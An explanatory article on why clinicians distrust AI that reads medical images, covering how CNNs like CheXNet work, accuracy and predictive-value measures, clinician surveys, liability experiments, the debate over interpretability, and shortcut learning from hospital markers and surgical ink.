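# Why clinicians distrust AI that reads medical images

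## How image-reading AI works and why it is hard to inspect

Image-reading AI is software that judges a medical image, such as an X-ray, a CT scan, a photograph of the skin or a slide of tissue, usually by giving a number for each abnormality it covers. It often does well in tests, sometimes as well as specialists. But many clinicians hesitate to act on its results, partly because it gives no reasons that a doctor could check.

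Most image-reading AI uses a convolutional neural network (CNN), which passes small learned filters over an image, layer after layer, and produces a score for each finding. Newer designs exist, but CNNs remain common. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Fahad, Sadib and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve studies from 2020 to 2025 in detail, and eleven of them used a CNN.

### One chest X-ray, from pixels to a score

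CheXNet, a pneumonia detector from Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), is a convenient example. It is old for the field, but recent work such as *Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It* (Seelaboyina and Khan, 2026) still uses its underlying design, DenseNet121, as a point of comparison.

To a computer an X-ray is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. CheXNet works on a grid of 224 by 224, or 50,176 pixels. The basic operation on that grid is convolution, which Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018), in *Convolutional neural networks*, explain for radiologists. A filter is a small grid of numbers, typically 3 by 3. The computer lays it over a patch of the same size, multiplies each pixel by the filter number that covers it, and adds the nine products. Suppose the patch straddles the edge of a rib, with dark lung on the left and brighter bone on the right:

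```
 patch            filter
 40  40  180      -1  0  1
 40  50  190      -1  0  1
 40  40  180      -1  0  1
```

The top row gives −40 + 0 + 180 = 140, the middle row 150 and the bottom row 140, for a total of 430. The same filter gives 0 over an even stretch of lung and a negative number over an edge that runs from bright to dark. The next step, a function called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The filter therefore detects one kind of edge. The computer slides it across the whole image and records the result at each position in a new grid called a feature map.

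DenseNet121 begins with 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, which move two pixels at a time and produce 64 feature maps of 112 by 112. Pooling then shrinks the maps to 56 by 56 by keeping only the largest value in each small window. Later filters work on feature maps instead of pixels, so they can respond to combinations of edges, then to combinations of those. In the design described in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016), each further step adds 32 maps, and at three points the network reduces the number of maps and halves their width and height. It ends with 1,024 maps of 7 by 7.

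In the last stage, the network averages each map down to one number, multiplies each of the 1,024 averages by a weight, and adds the results. The function 1/(1 + e^−z) then converts the sum, z, to a score between 0 and 1. A sum of 0.4 becomes a score of 0.60, which means a 60% chance of pneumonia only if the model is well calibrated. Someone must also choose a threshold to turn the score into a yes or a no. This X-ray is positive if the threshold is 0.5 and negative if it is 0.7.

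### Where the filters come from

Nobody writes the filters by hand. CheXNet started with weights from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and Rajpurkar and colleagues then adjusted them on chest X-rays. Their labels came from software that extracted diagnoses from radiologists' written reports. For each training image the network computes a score p, and a loss function measures how far it lies from the label y, which is 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise:

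loss = −w₊ · y · log p − w₋ · (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

For a patient with pneumonia, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 before weighting, and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The factor w₊ is the share of negative images in the training set and w₋ is the share of positive ones, which keeps the thousands of images without a rare disease from outweighing the few with it. For each weight in the network, the training program calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over small batches of images, 16 at a time for CheXNet, until performance on images held back for checking stops improving.

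A network with millions of weights can memorise the quirks of its training images and then do worse on new ones, a failure known as overfitting. Developers therefore divide their images into three sets. They use the training set to fit the weights and the validation set to compare versions of the network and choose settings such as the threshold. The test set should be used only once, at the end. For pneumonia, Rajpurkar and colleagues used 98,637 images for training, 6,351 for validation and 420 for testing, and kept all of each patient's images in the same set. Otherwise, the network could score better by recognising patients from its training images.

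The word "validation" causes some confusion. Yamashita and colleagues point out that in medicine it usually means what machine-learning researchers call testing. External validation, the kind that matters most to hospitals, means testing a model on patients from institutions that supplied none of its training data.

### Why the result is opaque

Anyone who has the file for such a network can read every weight and repeat every multiplication, but it is hard to say what the numbers mean. Yamashita and colleagues write that a deep network "does not leave an audit trail to explain its decisions".

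The most obvious obstacle is the number of weights. Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues (2021) list 6.968 million for DenseNet121 in *CheXtransfer*, and even the smallest of the 16 CNNs they tried on chest X-rays had 2.2 million. The edge filter above is easy to read because it has nine numbers and works directly on brightness. A typical 3 by 3 filter deep inside DenseNet121 has 1,152 numbers because it spans 128 feature maps, each already a mixture of earlier ones. The weights also depend partly on chance during training. When Seelaboyina and Khan trained DenseNet121 three times with different random settings, the three versions performed almost identically, so there is no single correct set of weights for an inspector to decode.

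Individual units in image networks, each a single number or map inside the network, commonly respond to several concepts, as *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) notes. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network that learns more features than it has units spreads them over shared units. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, measured the effect in MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports. They showed a second AI model the images that most strongly activated a unit, had it name what the images shared, and then checked whether it could use that name to pick out other images that activated the unit. Only two of MedCLIP's 512 raw units had names that let the second model do this with more than 70% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses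 the units as a much larger set of features, few of which are active at a time. This produced 21 such names, including "Pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly", which is an improvement but a modest one given the 8,192 new features, and no clinician confirmed the names.

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, got better results with CT and MRI. For one model, an automated judge chose the right description from five options for 83 of the 100 most promising features. But the scans excluded diseased patients, and the descriptions cover attributes such as the type of scan and the body region, which give a doctor little help in understanding why a model suspects cancer.

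Some researchers now doubt that networks are inherently tangled. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the mixing in early image networks came mostly from design faults that could be fixed. In InceptionV1, an older CNN for everyday photographs, almost none of the last-layer units were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% were. If this carries over to X-ray networks, one source of opacity may be fixable, but Cammarata's evidence comes from general image and language models.

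There remains the lack of any step that corresponds to a clinical sign. A radiologist who reports pneumonia can point to a white patch where there should be air, or to a heart border that has disappeared behind it. Training rewards CheXNet only for its final score, and nothing obliges any number along the way to stand for such a sign. (Heatmaps, which mark the regions said to have driven a score, are an attempt to fill this gap afterwards.)

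CURB-65, a score that doctors work out by hand to grade the severity of pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, raised urea in the blood, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. A doctor who gets a total of 3 knows which three items produced it, can repeat a doubtful blood test, and can discount the point for confusion if the patient has long-standing dementia. The last stage of CheXNet is also a weighted sum, but of 1,024 items that have no names.

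### Other designs

Vision transformers replace the CNN's sliding filter by cutting the image into patches and computing how strongly each patch should influence every other, so distant parts of the image can interact from the start. *Comparative Analysis of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Disease Classification* (2026) reports that they often need more training data than CNNs and can fail on small medical datasets.

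A foundation model is a large model that developers first train on broad data, often without labels, and then adapt to many tasks. The foundation model EVA-X, a transformer, learned from about 520,000 unlabelled chest X-rays by filling in hidden parts of the image. Seelaboyina and Khan adapted its small version, with 22 million weights, to 14 chest findings. It outperformed DenseNet121, but not when they used the training settings they had chosen for the older networks.

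Vision-language models take images and text and answer in text, such as a draft radiology report. Their output reads like an explanation, but it comes from the same kind of uninspected arithmetic. None of these designs makes the inner steps easier to check, and most have more weights than the CNNs they compete with.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Because clinicians cannot easily check the AI's reasoning, they rely heavily on measures of how often its answers are right. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the test clears. Lowering the threshold for flagging a patient increases sensitivity but reduces specificity, so the test catches more disease but also produces more false alarms.

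The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random diseased patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. In Seelaboyina and Khan's test, DenseNet121 reached an average AUC of 0.805 to 0.809 across the 14 findings, and EVA-X reached about 0.828. Even when the AUC is good, a doctor can't interpret one positive result without also knowing the threshold and how common the disease is.

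The figure a doctor needs at that moment is the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. It depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. Take a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and give it 1,000 patients in a screening programme, where 1% are ill, and 1,000 in a specialist clinic, where 30% are:

| | 1% have the disease | 30% have the disease |
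|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 10 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 9 | 270 |
| Patients without the disease | 990 | 700 |
| Wrongly flagged | 99 | 70 |
| Positive predictive value | 9 of 108, about 8% | 270 of 340, about 79% |

The model is the same in both columns. In the screening programme it raises eleven false alarms for every true one, so a doctor there is right to doubt each flag. A negative result is correct 99.9% of the time in screening and about 95% in the clinic. EVA-X showed a similar gap on a real benchmark where many of the findings are rare, with an AUC of 0.828 but an average precision (roughly, the positive predictive value averaged over thresholds) of only 0.309.

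### Trust and reliance

When people say clinicians "trust" such a model, they may mean an attitude or a behaviour. Research on automation calls the attitude trust and the behaviour reliance. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of dermatologists, follows Lee and See in defining trust as the belief that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is whether the doctor follows the model's advice.

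Clinicians' reported trust in an AI recommendation may not match whether they accept it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants gave wrong recommendations lower trust ratings on average than correct ones, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. So a low trust rating is weak evidence that a clinician will override the AI.

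Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A radiologist under-relies on AI if she reads an X-ray as clear and keeps that reading after the AI correctly flags pneumonia. She over-relies on it if she abandons a correct reading because of a wrong flag. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, describes one approach that uses two ratios. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. A doctor who accepts all of the AI's advice gets a perfect score on the first ratio and zero on the second.

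## What clinicians say they distrust and whether they need reasons

Most evidence on clinicians' trust in image-reading AI comes from surveys, which measure attitudes but not how much clinicians rely on the AI. In recent surveys, lack of trust ranks alongside obstacles such as price and awkward software.

### What radiologists report

*Assessing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging* (Nenow, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2024 survey of members of the Society of Breast Imaging. Among those who answered on barriers to adopting AI, 71.5% named cost, 63.3% lack of trust and 62.0% the difficulty of fitting it into existing software. Those who named lack of trust may have been thinking of colleagues or patients rather than themselves. Of the 162 respondents, 100 named lack of trust and 90 already used AI to find suspicious areas on mammograms, so at least 28 did both. Respondents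 also named leading sources of false alarms, with about three quarters citing scars from earlier surgery and 69% citing benign calcifications.

Those 162 people were 7.2% of the 2,264 members invited. In a random sample, the 63.3% would have a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way, but that margin doesn't apply here because members chose whether to respond. The share of the whole society that saw trust as a barrier could be anywhere from 4%, if none of the members who didn't respond held that view, to 97%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone can't narrow the range.

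Centini, Fedorov and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2025) had an even lower response to their survey, *Radiologists’ perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in emergency radiology*. They sent about 5,000 emails to addresses taken from radiology journals and received 57 replies (1.1%), 91% of them from academic hospitals. Of the 57, 93% knew of AI tools but only 28% used them often. A third were uncomfortable relying on AI for a diagnosis, while about half were somewhat or very comfortable. Their main concerns were accuracy (15 people), integration (13) and cost (12). Nine suggested improving accuracy and reliability, and five suggested improving interpretability. The share who do not use AI is given as 23%, 33% and 39% in different parts of the paper, and only the last figure refers specifically to emergency imaging.

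Low use is weak evidence of distrust, because many clinicians have no AI to use. Lack of access was the main barrier in *Augmenting, Not Replacing* (2025), a survey of 193 Italian clinicians and medical physicists, mostly in specialties that work with images. Among those who were not physicists, 40% said their workplace had no AI. The researchers recruited through professional associations and by having participants pass the survey on, and they describe the sample as unrepresentative. Respondents did worry that AI results are not interpretable and that developers ignore clinical practice. Most said that if an AI result contradicted their own diagnosis, they would look for the cause before deciding which to keep.

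Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 trainees from one university's hospitals and asked directly about reasons. Forty-two of the 46 called explainability a prerequisite for trust. Yet most of the 46 also said that an unexplained model might have a place in their work if it consistently performed as well as radiologists. In judging a model's output, they ranked the model's performance first, its confidence second and the quality of its explanations third. External validation was crucial to 78%, and 74% wanted prospective validation, which tests a model on new patients as they arrive.

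These answers may be compatible, because the question about the unexplained model assumed that it consistently matches radiologists, which a doctor rarely knows. When clinicians ask for explanations, they may therefore partly want evidence that the model is accurate. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025), a statement by 18 experts, likewise cites evidence that physicians do not necessarily mind a lack of explanations if a diagnostic system is properly validated and they have other detailed information about it.

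Bias in the training data also concerned 86% of the senior radiologists in Ketabi and colleagues' survey, compared with 45% of the trainees, but only half thought an explainable model would be better at revealing it. The seniors wanted the kind of reasons radiologists give each other. Nearly all respondents justify a diagnosis to colleagues by pointing to features of the image, and 86% of the seniors, but none of the trainees, said they wanted a model to use standard reporting scales such as BI-RADS, which grades findings on breast images.

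Small, self-selected samples like these can show that a concern exists and what clinicians mean by it. They can also be used to compare answers from the same people, such as the two answers about explanations. They can't show how common distrust is in the profession or whether it is rising. Comparing surveys is also risky because researchers mean different things by trust. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies and found that only 15 defined trust, each differently.

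### The record of computer-aided detection

Radiologists also have a precedent for distrust. Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram so that the radiologist looks at them again. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, the US Food and Drug Administration first approved CAD for mammography in 1998, public health insurance was paying for it by 2002, and radiologists used it on 74% of US mammograms by 2008.

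Later studies of CAD in ordinary practice found poor results. Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied community mammography centres between 1998 and 2002 and found that radiologists read less accurately overall with CAD. A 2011 study found that CAD led radiologists to recall more healthy women for further tests, without finding more cancers or finding them at an earlier stage. Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied digital mammograms and also found no improvement in accuracy. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), however, acknowledged in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* that CAD's value in practice was disputed but expected it to become increasingly important once designers had dealt with some neglected issues.

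An early reader study suggests how a tool that finds cancers can fail to help. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms with and without CAD. Thirty-one of the mammograms came from women who had been cleared at screening but whose cancer was found before the next round. With CAD, the share of readings that identified a cancer rose from 32.2% to 42.1%. But the software also marked 82% of the cancer-free cases, and the share of readings of cancer-free cases that ended in a recall rose from 16.9% to 23.9%.

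In that study a quarter of the women had cancer. In a screening programme where 1% do, the same changes would mean that for every 1,000 women screened, about one more cancer was found and about 69 more healthy women were recalled. The study used unusually difficult cancers, so these numbers are only an illustration of how a real gain in sensitivity can be small compared with the increase in false alarms.

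Opacity had little to do with this failure, because radiologists could see every mark and examine the tissue under it. CAD's record does justify doubting that regulatory approval and promising early tests prove benefit, since CAD had both. It is weaker evidence against today's mammography AI, which uses different methods and has done better in trials.

### Liability

Many radiologists already worry about lawsuits. In a Society of Breast Imaging survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, fear of being sued was the third most common source of stress, affecting over 52% of respondents. AI makes it less clear who is to blame. According to *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, traditional legal doctrine holds the clinician liable, and a model's opacity makes it harder to establish what caused an error. Doctors were split in a European survey also cited in *Radiologist burnout*: 41% expected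 the radiologist to be responsible for an AI system's errors, and another 41% preferred to share responsibility with the manufacturer.

Bernstein and colleagues tested in 2025 how AI might affect a jury. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged a radiologist whom a patient or family was suing over a missed abnormality. One group read about a brain bleed and the other about a cancer. Within each group, the researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided against the radiologist:

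| What the participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had found fared significantly worse with jurors than one who worked without AI. When the AI missed it too, the radiologist did not fare significantly better than one without AI. Jurors were more lenient when they were given the AI's error rates, though much less so in the cancer case. A tool whose positive results are wrong half the time would be good for screening, though it may sound poor to a juror. In the earlier screening example, 92% of the model's positive results were wrong.

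So a radiologist has reason to be wary even of an accurate model, because each correct flag she overrules could later count against her. Her safest response is to act on more flags, including doubtful ones, and the CAD studies show the effects of doing so. However, the experiment covered only missed disease, and did not test how jurors would judge a radiologist who accepted a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for a biopsy.

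Experiments on treatment decisions had similar results. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, described a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on chemotherapy. When the system recommended the standard dose, US adults rated accepting the advice as more reasonable than rejecting it, by 5.45 to 4.74 on a seven-point scale. German physicians, the profession from which German courts draw their experts, gave ratings of 6.03 and 5.31. When the system recommended an unusual dose, accepting and rejecting the advice received similar ratings. The researchers conclude that malpractice law does not necessarily discourage the use of AI. The law may, however, discourage doctors from disagreeing with the AI's advice.

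How a hospital organises the work may also matter. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports on a 2026 follow-up by Bernstein's group, in which nearly 300 mock jurors considered a case of a missed brain bleed. About 75% found fault with a radiologist who had read the scan once, and 53% with one who had read it twice. All these results come from people reading short written cases, with no lawyers, opposing experts or deliberation. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* also points out that most malpractice suits against radiologists never reach trial. The findings are therefore better evidence of what radiologists have reason to fear than of what courts will do.

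### Whether accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London questioned in 2019 whether doctors should count a lack of reasons against an accurate model, arguing that medicine itself has never met such a standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium works in mood disorders is still uncertain. Experienced doctors often can't explain how they reached a judgement either.

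London adds that plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent cancer from returning, until clinical trials proved them wrong. London argues that careful testing of whether something works is what matters. Choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand leads to missed diagnoses, and London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice".

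The comparison with drugs is sound but leaves out some differences. A model's accuracy can change with the scanner and the patients, whereas an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital. Drug trials also usually measure what happens to patients, while much of the evidence for image-reading AI measures only how often it is right. London accepts both points and asks that models be tested on varied data, evaluated in trials with outcomes that matter to patients, and used only for the tasks tested. Few doctors can assume that the model they use meets all these conditions.

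A doctor also has to handle disagreements with a model one at a time. Suppose a radiologist is right in 90% of cases and a model in 95%, and that their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 yes-or-no cases they will disagree about 140 times, with the model right in 95 of those cases and the radiologist in 45. If she always defers to the model, she gets 950 cases right instead of 900, which illustrates London's argument. If she could tell which disagreements the model had got wrong, she would get 995 right. She can't identify those 45 cases from the model's overall accuracy, but a good reason might help her do so. Real gains would be smaller, because doctors and models tend to find the same cases hard.

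London's opponents often cite a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment saved them. A hospital that used the score to decide who could go home would have endangered patients with asthma. London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under usual care, and that the mistake would be using it for a different decision.

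That is right, but a test on past records would not have exposed the danger, because those records reflect the same intensive care. The researchers preferred a simpler model whose weight for asthma they could see and change. A trial might also have exposed the danger, though at some risk to its patients.

### The case for interpretable models

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reply that an accurate model doesn't help patients until a doctor acts on its output. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. This aversion is most common when the user is an expert, has seen the algorithm make a mistake, or finds it opaque, and all three conditions are common in radiology.

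To illustrate their argument, suppose radiologists overlook 100 tumours. An opaque model flags 80 of them, but the radiologists act on only half of those flags, so 40 patients benefit. A more interpretable model that flags only 70 would help more patients if the radiologists acted on more than 57% of its flags. They would also have to avoid accepting more of its false alarms. Experiments would have to test whether they would do both, and *To explain or not to explain?* gives some reason for doubt. It cites experimental evidence that explanations may not make people more likely to follow an AI system, and may make its wrong predictions harder to recognise.

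Hatherley and colleagues also argue that if clinicians prefer interpretable models, developers have reason to supply them even if the preference is a prejudice, because clinicians may not use models that aren't interpretable. This argument is weaker than their main one, because it would equally support an explanation that reassured doctors without giving them any true information about the model. The mammography record better supports their main point, since CAD found cancers that radiologists had missed but didn't improve radiologists' accuracy in practice. But it also supports London, because careful trials before widespread adoption might have revealed the failure.

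The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes the idea that interpretable models must be less accurate. As Hatherley and colleagues report, Rudin argued in 2019 that simpler models often perform about as well as deep networks, and that people who can understand how a model works can also find and fix its faults. She would allow an opaque model in high-stakes decisions only if no interpretable model can match it. Developers would therefore have to justify using an opaque model, which means at least trying to build an interpretable one.

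Rudin's claim is most convincing for data that already have meaning, such as the items in the CURB-65 pneumonia score. A single pixel has no meaning on its own, so an interpretable image model must first turn pixels into something a doctor recognises, and that step may be opaque or wrong. Rudin and a co-author cite image models that were constrained to be interpretable without a significant loss of accuracy. These few examples show that interpretability doesn't always reduce accuracy, but not that an equally good interpretable model exists for every task in radiology.

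### Explanations for a single patient

A common compromise is to keep the opaque network and add a post hoc explanation, which is computed afterwards for a model that was not built to be interpretable. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that such methods are unlikely to create justified trust or expose bias when a doctor is deciding about one patient. It recommends relying on thorough internal and external validation instead.

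Hatherley and colleagues favour interpretability but share many of these doubts. A post hoc explanation only approximates what the network computed, so the doctor has to question the explanation as well as the result. It may also describe how the model reached a result without giving any reason to believe that result. If software highlights part of a breast scan and the radiologist sees nothing wrong there, the highlight gives her little reason to change her mind.

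This objection concerns the methods available in 2021, and better ones could answer it. They had not by April 2026, when *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* still described post hoc explanations as unstable and only partly faithful to the model's logic. The recommendation to rely on validation is harder to fault, and it matches what most of Ketabi and colleagues' respondents wanted. But validation measures average performance, so the radiologist in the earlier example would still face the same 140 disagreements.

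Doctors already manage that problem with laboratory tests. They know roughly how often a test is wrong, consider how likely the disease was before the test, and repeat the test or order another if the result doesn't fit. They can treat an AI score the same way if they know its error rates for patients like theirs and have other evidence to compare it with. Without those, an accuracy figure from another hospital is of little use to them, and asking for reasons is understandable even if current explanations can't provide good ones.

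Some philosophers want reasons for purposes that accuracy can't serve. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (Mattioli and Pelillo, 2026) reviews the replies to London, including Herzog's view that trust also requires justification and accountability. It also discusses Boge and Mosig, who want medical explanations to be testable claims about causes. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, accept that doctors would have a duty to follow AI if it became more accurate and reliable than they are. But they see a conflict with involving patients in decisions, because doctors can't explain an AI's recommendation to patients if nobody understands how the AI reached it.

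How much a model's reasoning matters in imaging depends on what happens after the scan. If a model flags a mammogram and a biopsy then finds cancer, the patient has surgery because of the biopsy result, and the model's reasoning hardly matters by then. It matters much more when no further test will settle the question and clinicians use the model's score to decide whether to treat someone.

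## Models that recognise the hospital instead of the disease

A model can score well in tests by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Shortcuts include pen marks, lettering on the film and the general look of one hospital's images. A model that depends on them may do much worse elsewhere, so clinicians have good reason to distrust a high AUC.

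### Why training favours shortcuts

Training reduces a loss that depends only on the model's scores and the labels. This calculation does not distinguish a white patch in the lung from a letter in the corner of the film. If both help predict the label, training will strengthen the weights that respond to each, and the letter is usually easier to detect.

Suppose two hospitals each supply X-rays of 1,000 patients. Hospital A treats very sick people, and 30% of its patients have pneumonia, compared with 2% at hospital B. A network that has learned only the overall rate gives every patient a score of 0.16, since 320 of the 2,000 have pneumonia. Its average loss is 0.44, leaving out the weighting for rare findings. If it then learns to tell the hospitals apart, it can give 0.30 to every patient from A and 0.02 to every patient from B. This lets the network, without learning anything about lungs,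 reduce its loss by about a fifth, to 0.35.

To find the AUC of this network, pair each of the 320 ill patients with each of the 1,680 healthy ones:

| Ill patient from | Healthy patient from | Pairs | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 294,000 | Ill patient |
| A | A | 210,000 | Tie |
| B | B | 19,600 | Tie |
| B | A | 14,000 | Healthy patient |

A tie counts as half, so the AUC is (294,000 + 114,800) / 537,600, or about 0.76. Within either hospital, a doctor would see the same score for every patient, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5.

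The greater the difference between the hospitals' disease rates, the more the network gains from recognising the hospital. If all the ill patients came from hospital A and all the healthy ones from hospital B, a network that could only tell the two hospitals apart would reach a perfect AUC of 1.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a similar effect in real data. They trained a neural network with CheXNet's design on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of images had a pneumonia label, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They kept X-rays from an Indiana hospital network, where 1.0% had the label, for outside testing.

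On new patients from Mount Sinai and the NIH together, the model had an AUC of 0.931. Ranking those patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. On patients from Indiana, the model's AUC was 0.815.

When tested separately on patients from each training hospital, the model scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as models trained at only one of the two (0.802 and 0.750). Nearly all of the apparent gain from pooling therefore came from comparing patients across hospitals, which doctors don't need a model to do. The pooled model did no worse in Indiana than the single-hospital models, but the figure of 0.931 didn't describe its performance at any of the three hospitals.

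Zech and colleagues then varied the shortcut deliberately. They built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. Only the split between the hospitals changed:

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | AUC, new patients from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
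| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model that scored worst in internal testing scored best in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the differences in the last column are uncertain. But the gap between internal and outside results is clear in every unbalanced set.

A separate network could identify the hospital from the image for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Hiding the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. They suspected that the network was also picking up subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress images.

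Training at a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored one set with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

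Some of the difference in pneumonia rates may have come from how the X-rays were labelled rather than from differences between the patients. The labelling software for Mount Sinai counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites.

### COVID-19 and separate sources

The COVID-19 pandemic produced an extreme version of the two-hospital example. Researchers who wanted to train a detector quickly often took their positive X-rays from one collection and their negative ones from another. A network could then get every training label right by recognising which collection each X-ray came from.

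DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) tested what such networks learn. According to the Allen School, their department at the University of Washington, they trained several CNNs on data assembled in the same way as in the published studies. The networks did well on held-back images from the same collections, but their accuracy fell by half on images meant to represent new hospitals. Heatmaps and computer-generated images indicated that the networks were using text markers, the edges of the image and the patient's position.

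The researchers also trained networks on a second dataset, from a single region, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts. The networks' performance on outside data fell by a similar amount. Collecting images from similar places therefore does not prevent shortcuts if the positive and negative cases still differ in some other way.

DeGrave thought that doctors rarely or never used these models in patient care, partly because a laboratory test could diagnose COVID-19. The study is better evidence of how easily published results can mislead than of harm to patients.

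### Ink on the skin

Comparisons between hospitals leave some doubt about the cause, because the patients differ as well as the images. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues removed that doubt by photographing the same skin lesions before and after marking the skin with the violet ink that surgeons use. They tested a melanoma detector already approved for sale in Europe on both sets of photographs, which showed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas. They also cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink.

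| | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Harmless moles flagged (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

Ink marks on the skin more than tripled the model's false alarms for melanoma. A likely reason is that doctors mark lesions they are worried about, so the melanomas in the training images had ink beside them more often than the harmless moles did.

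The AUC fell only slightly because the ink raised the scores of both melanomas and harmless moles, leaving much of the ranking intact. A hospital that looked only at the AUC could easily have missed the problem. The problem would matter even more in a clinic that marks only some lesions, because a marked harmless mole could then rank above an unmarked melanoma.

### How to find a shortcut

The most obvious way to check for a shortcut is to test the model at another site. A drop in performance doesn't prove that the model uses one, because the new site may have harder cases or different labels. A shortcut will also work at the new site if it relies on a visible treatment that hospitals everywhere use, such as a chest drain for a collapsed lung, so a good result doesn't rule one out.

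Developers who train a model on data from several hospitals can also report the AUC for each hospital separately. This needs no new data, and in the pneumonia study it would have been enough to show that something was wrong.

Researchers can also look for shortcuts by changing the image. If a model still predicts pneumonia well after they cover the lungs, it must be using something else. If its score changes when they cover a marker in the corner, it was using the marker. These tests work best for shortcuts that a person can see and remove, and are less useful when most of the image carries traces of the hospital.

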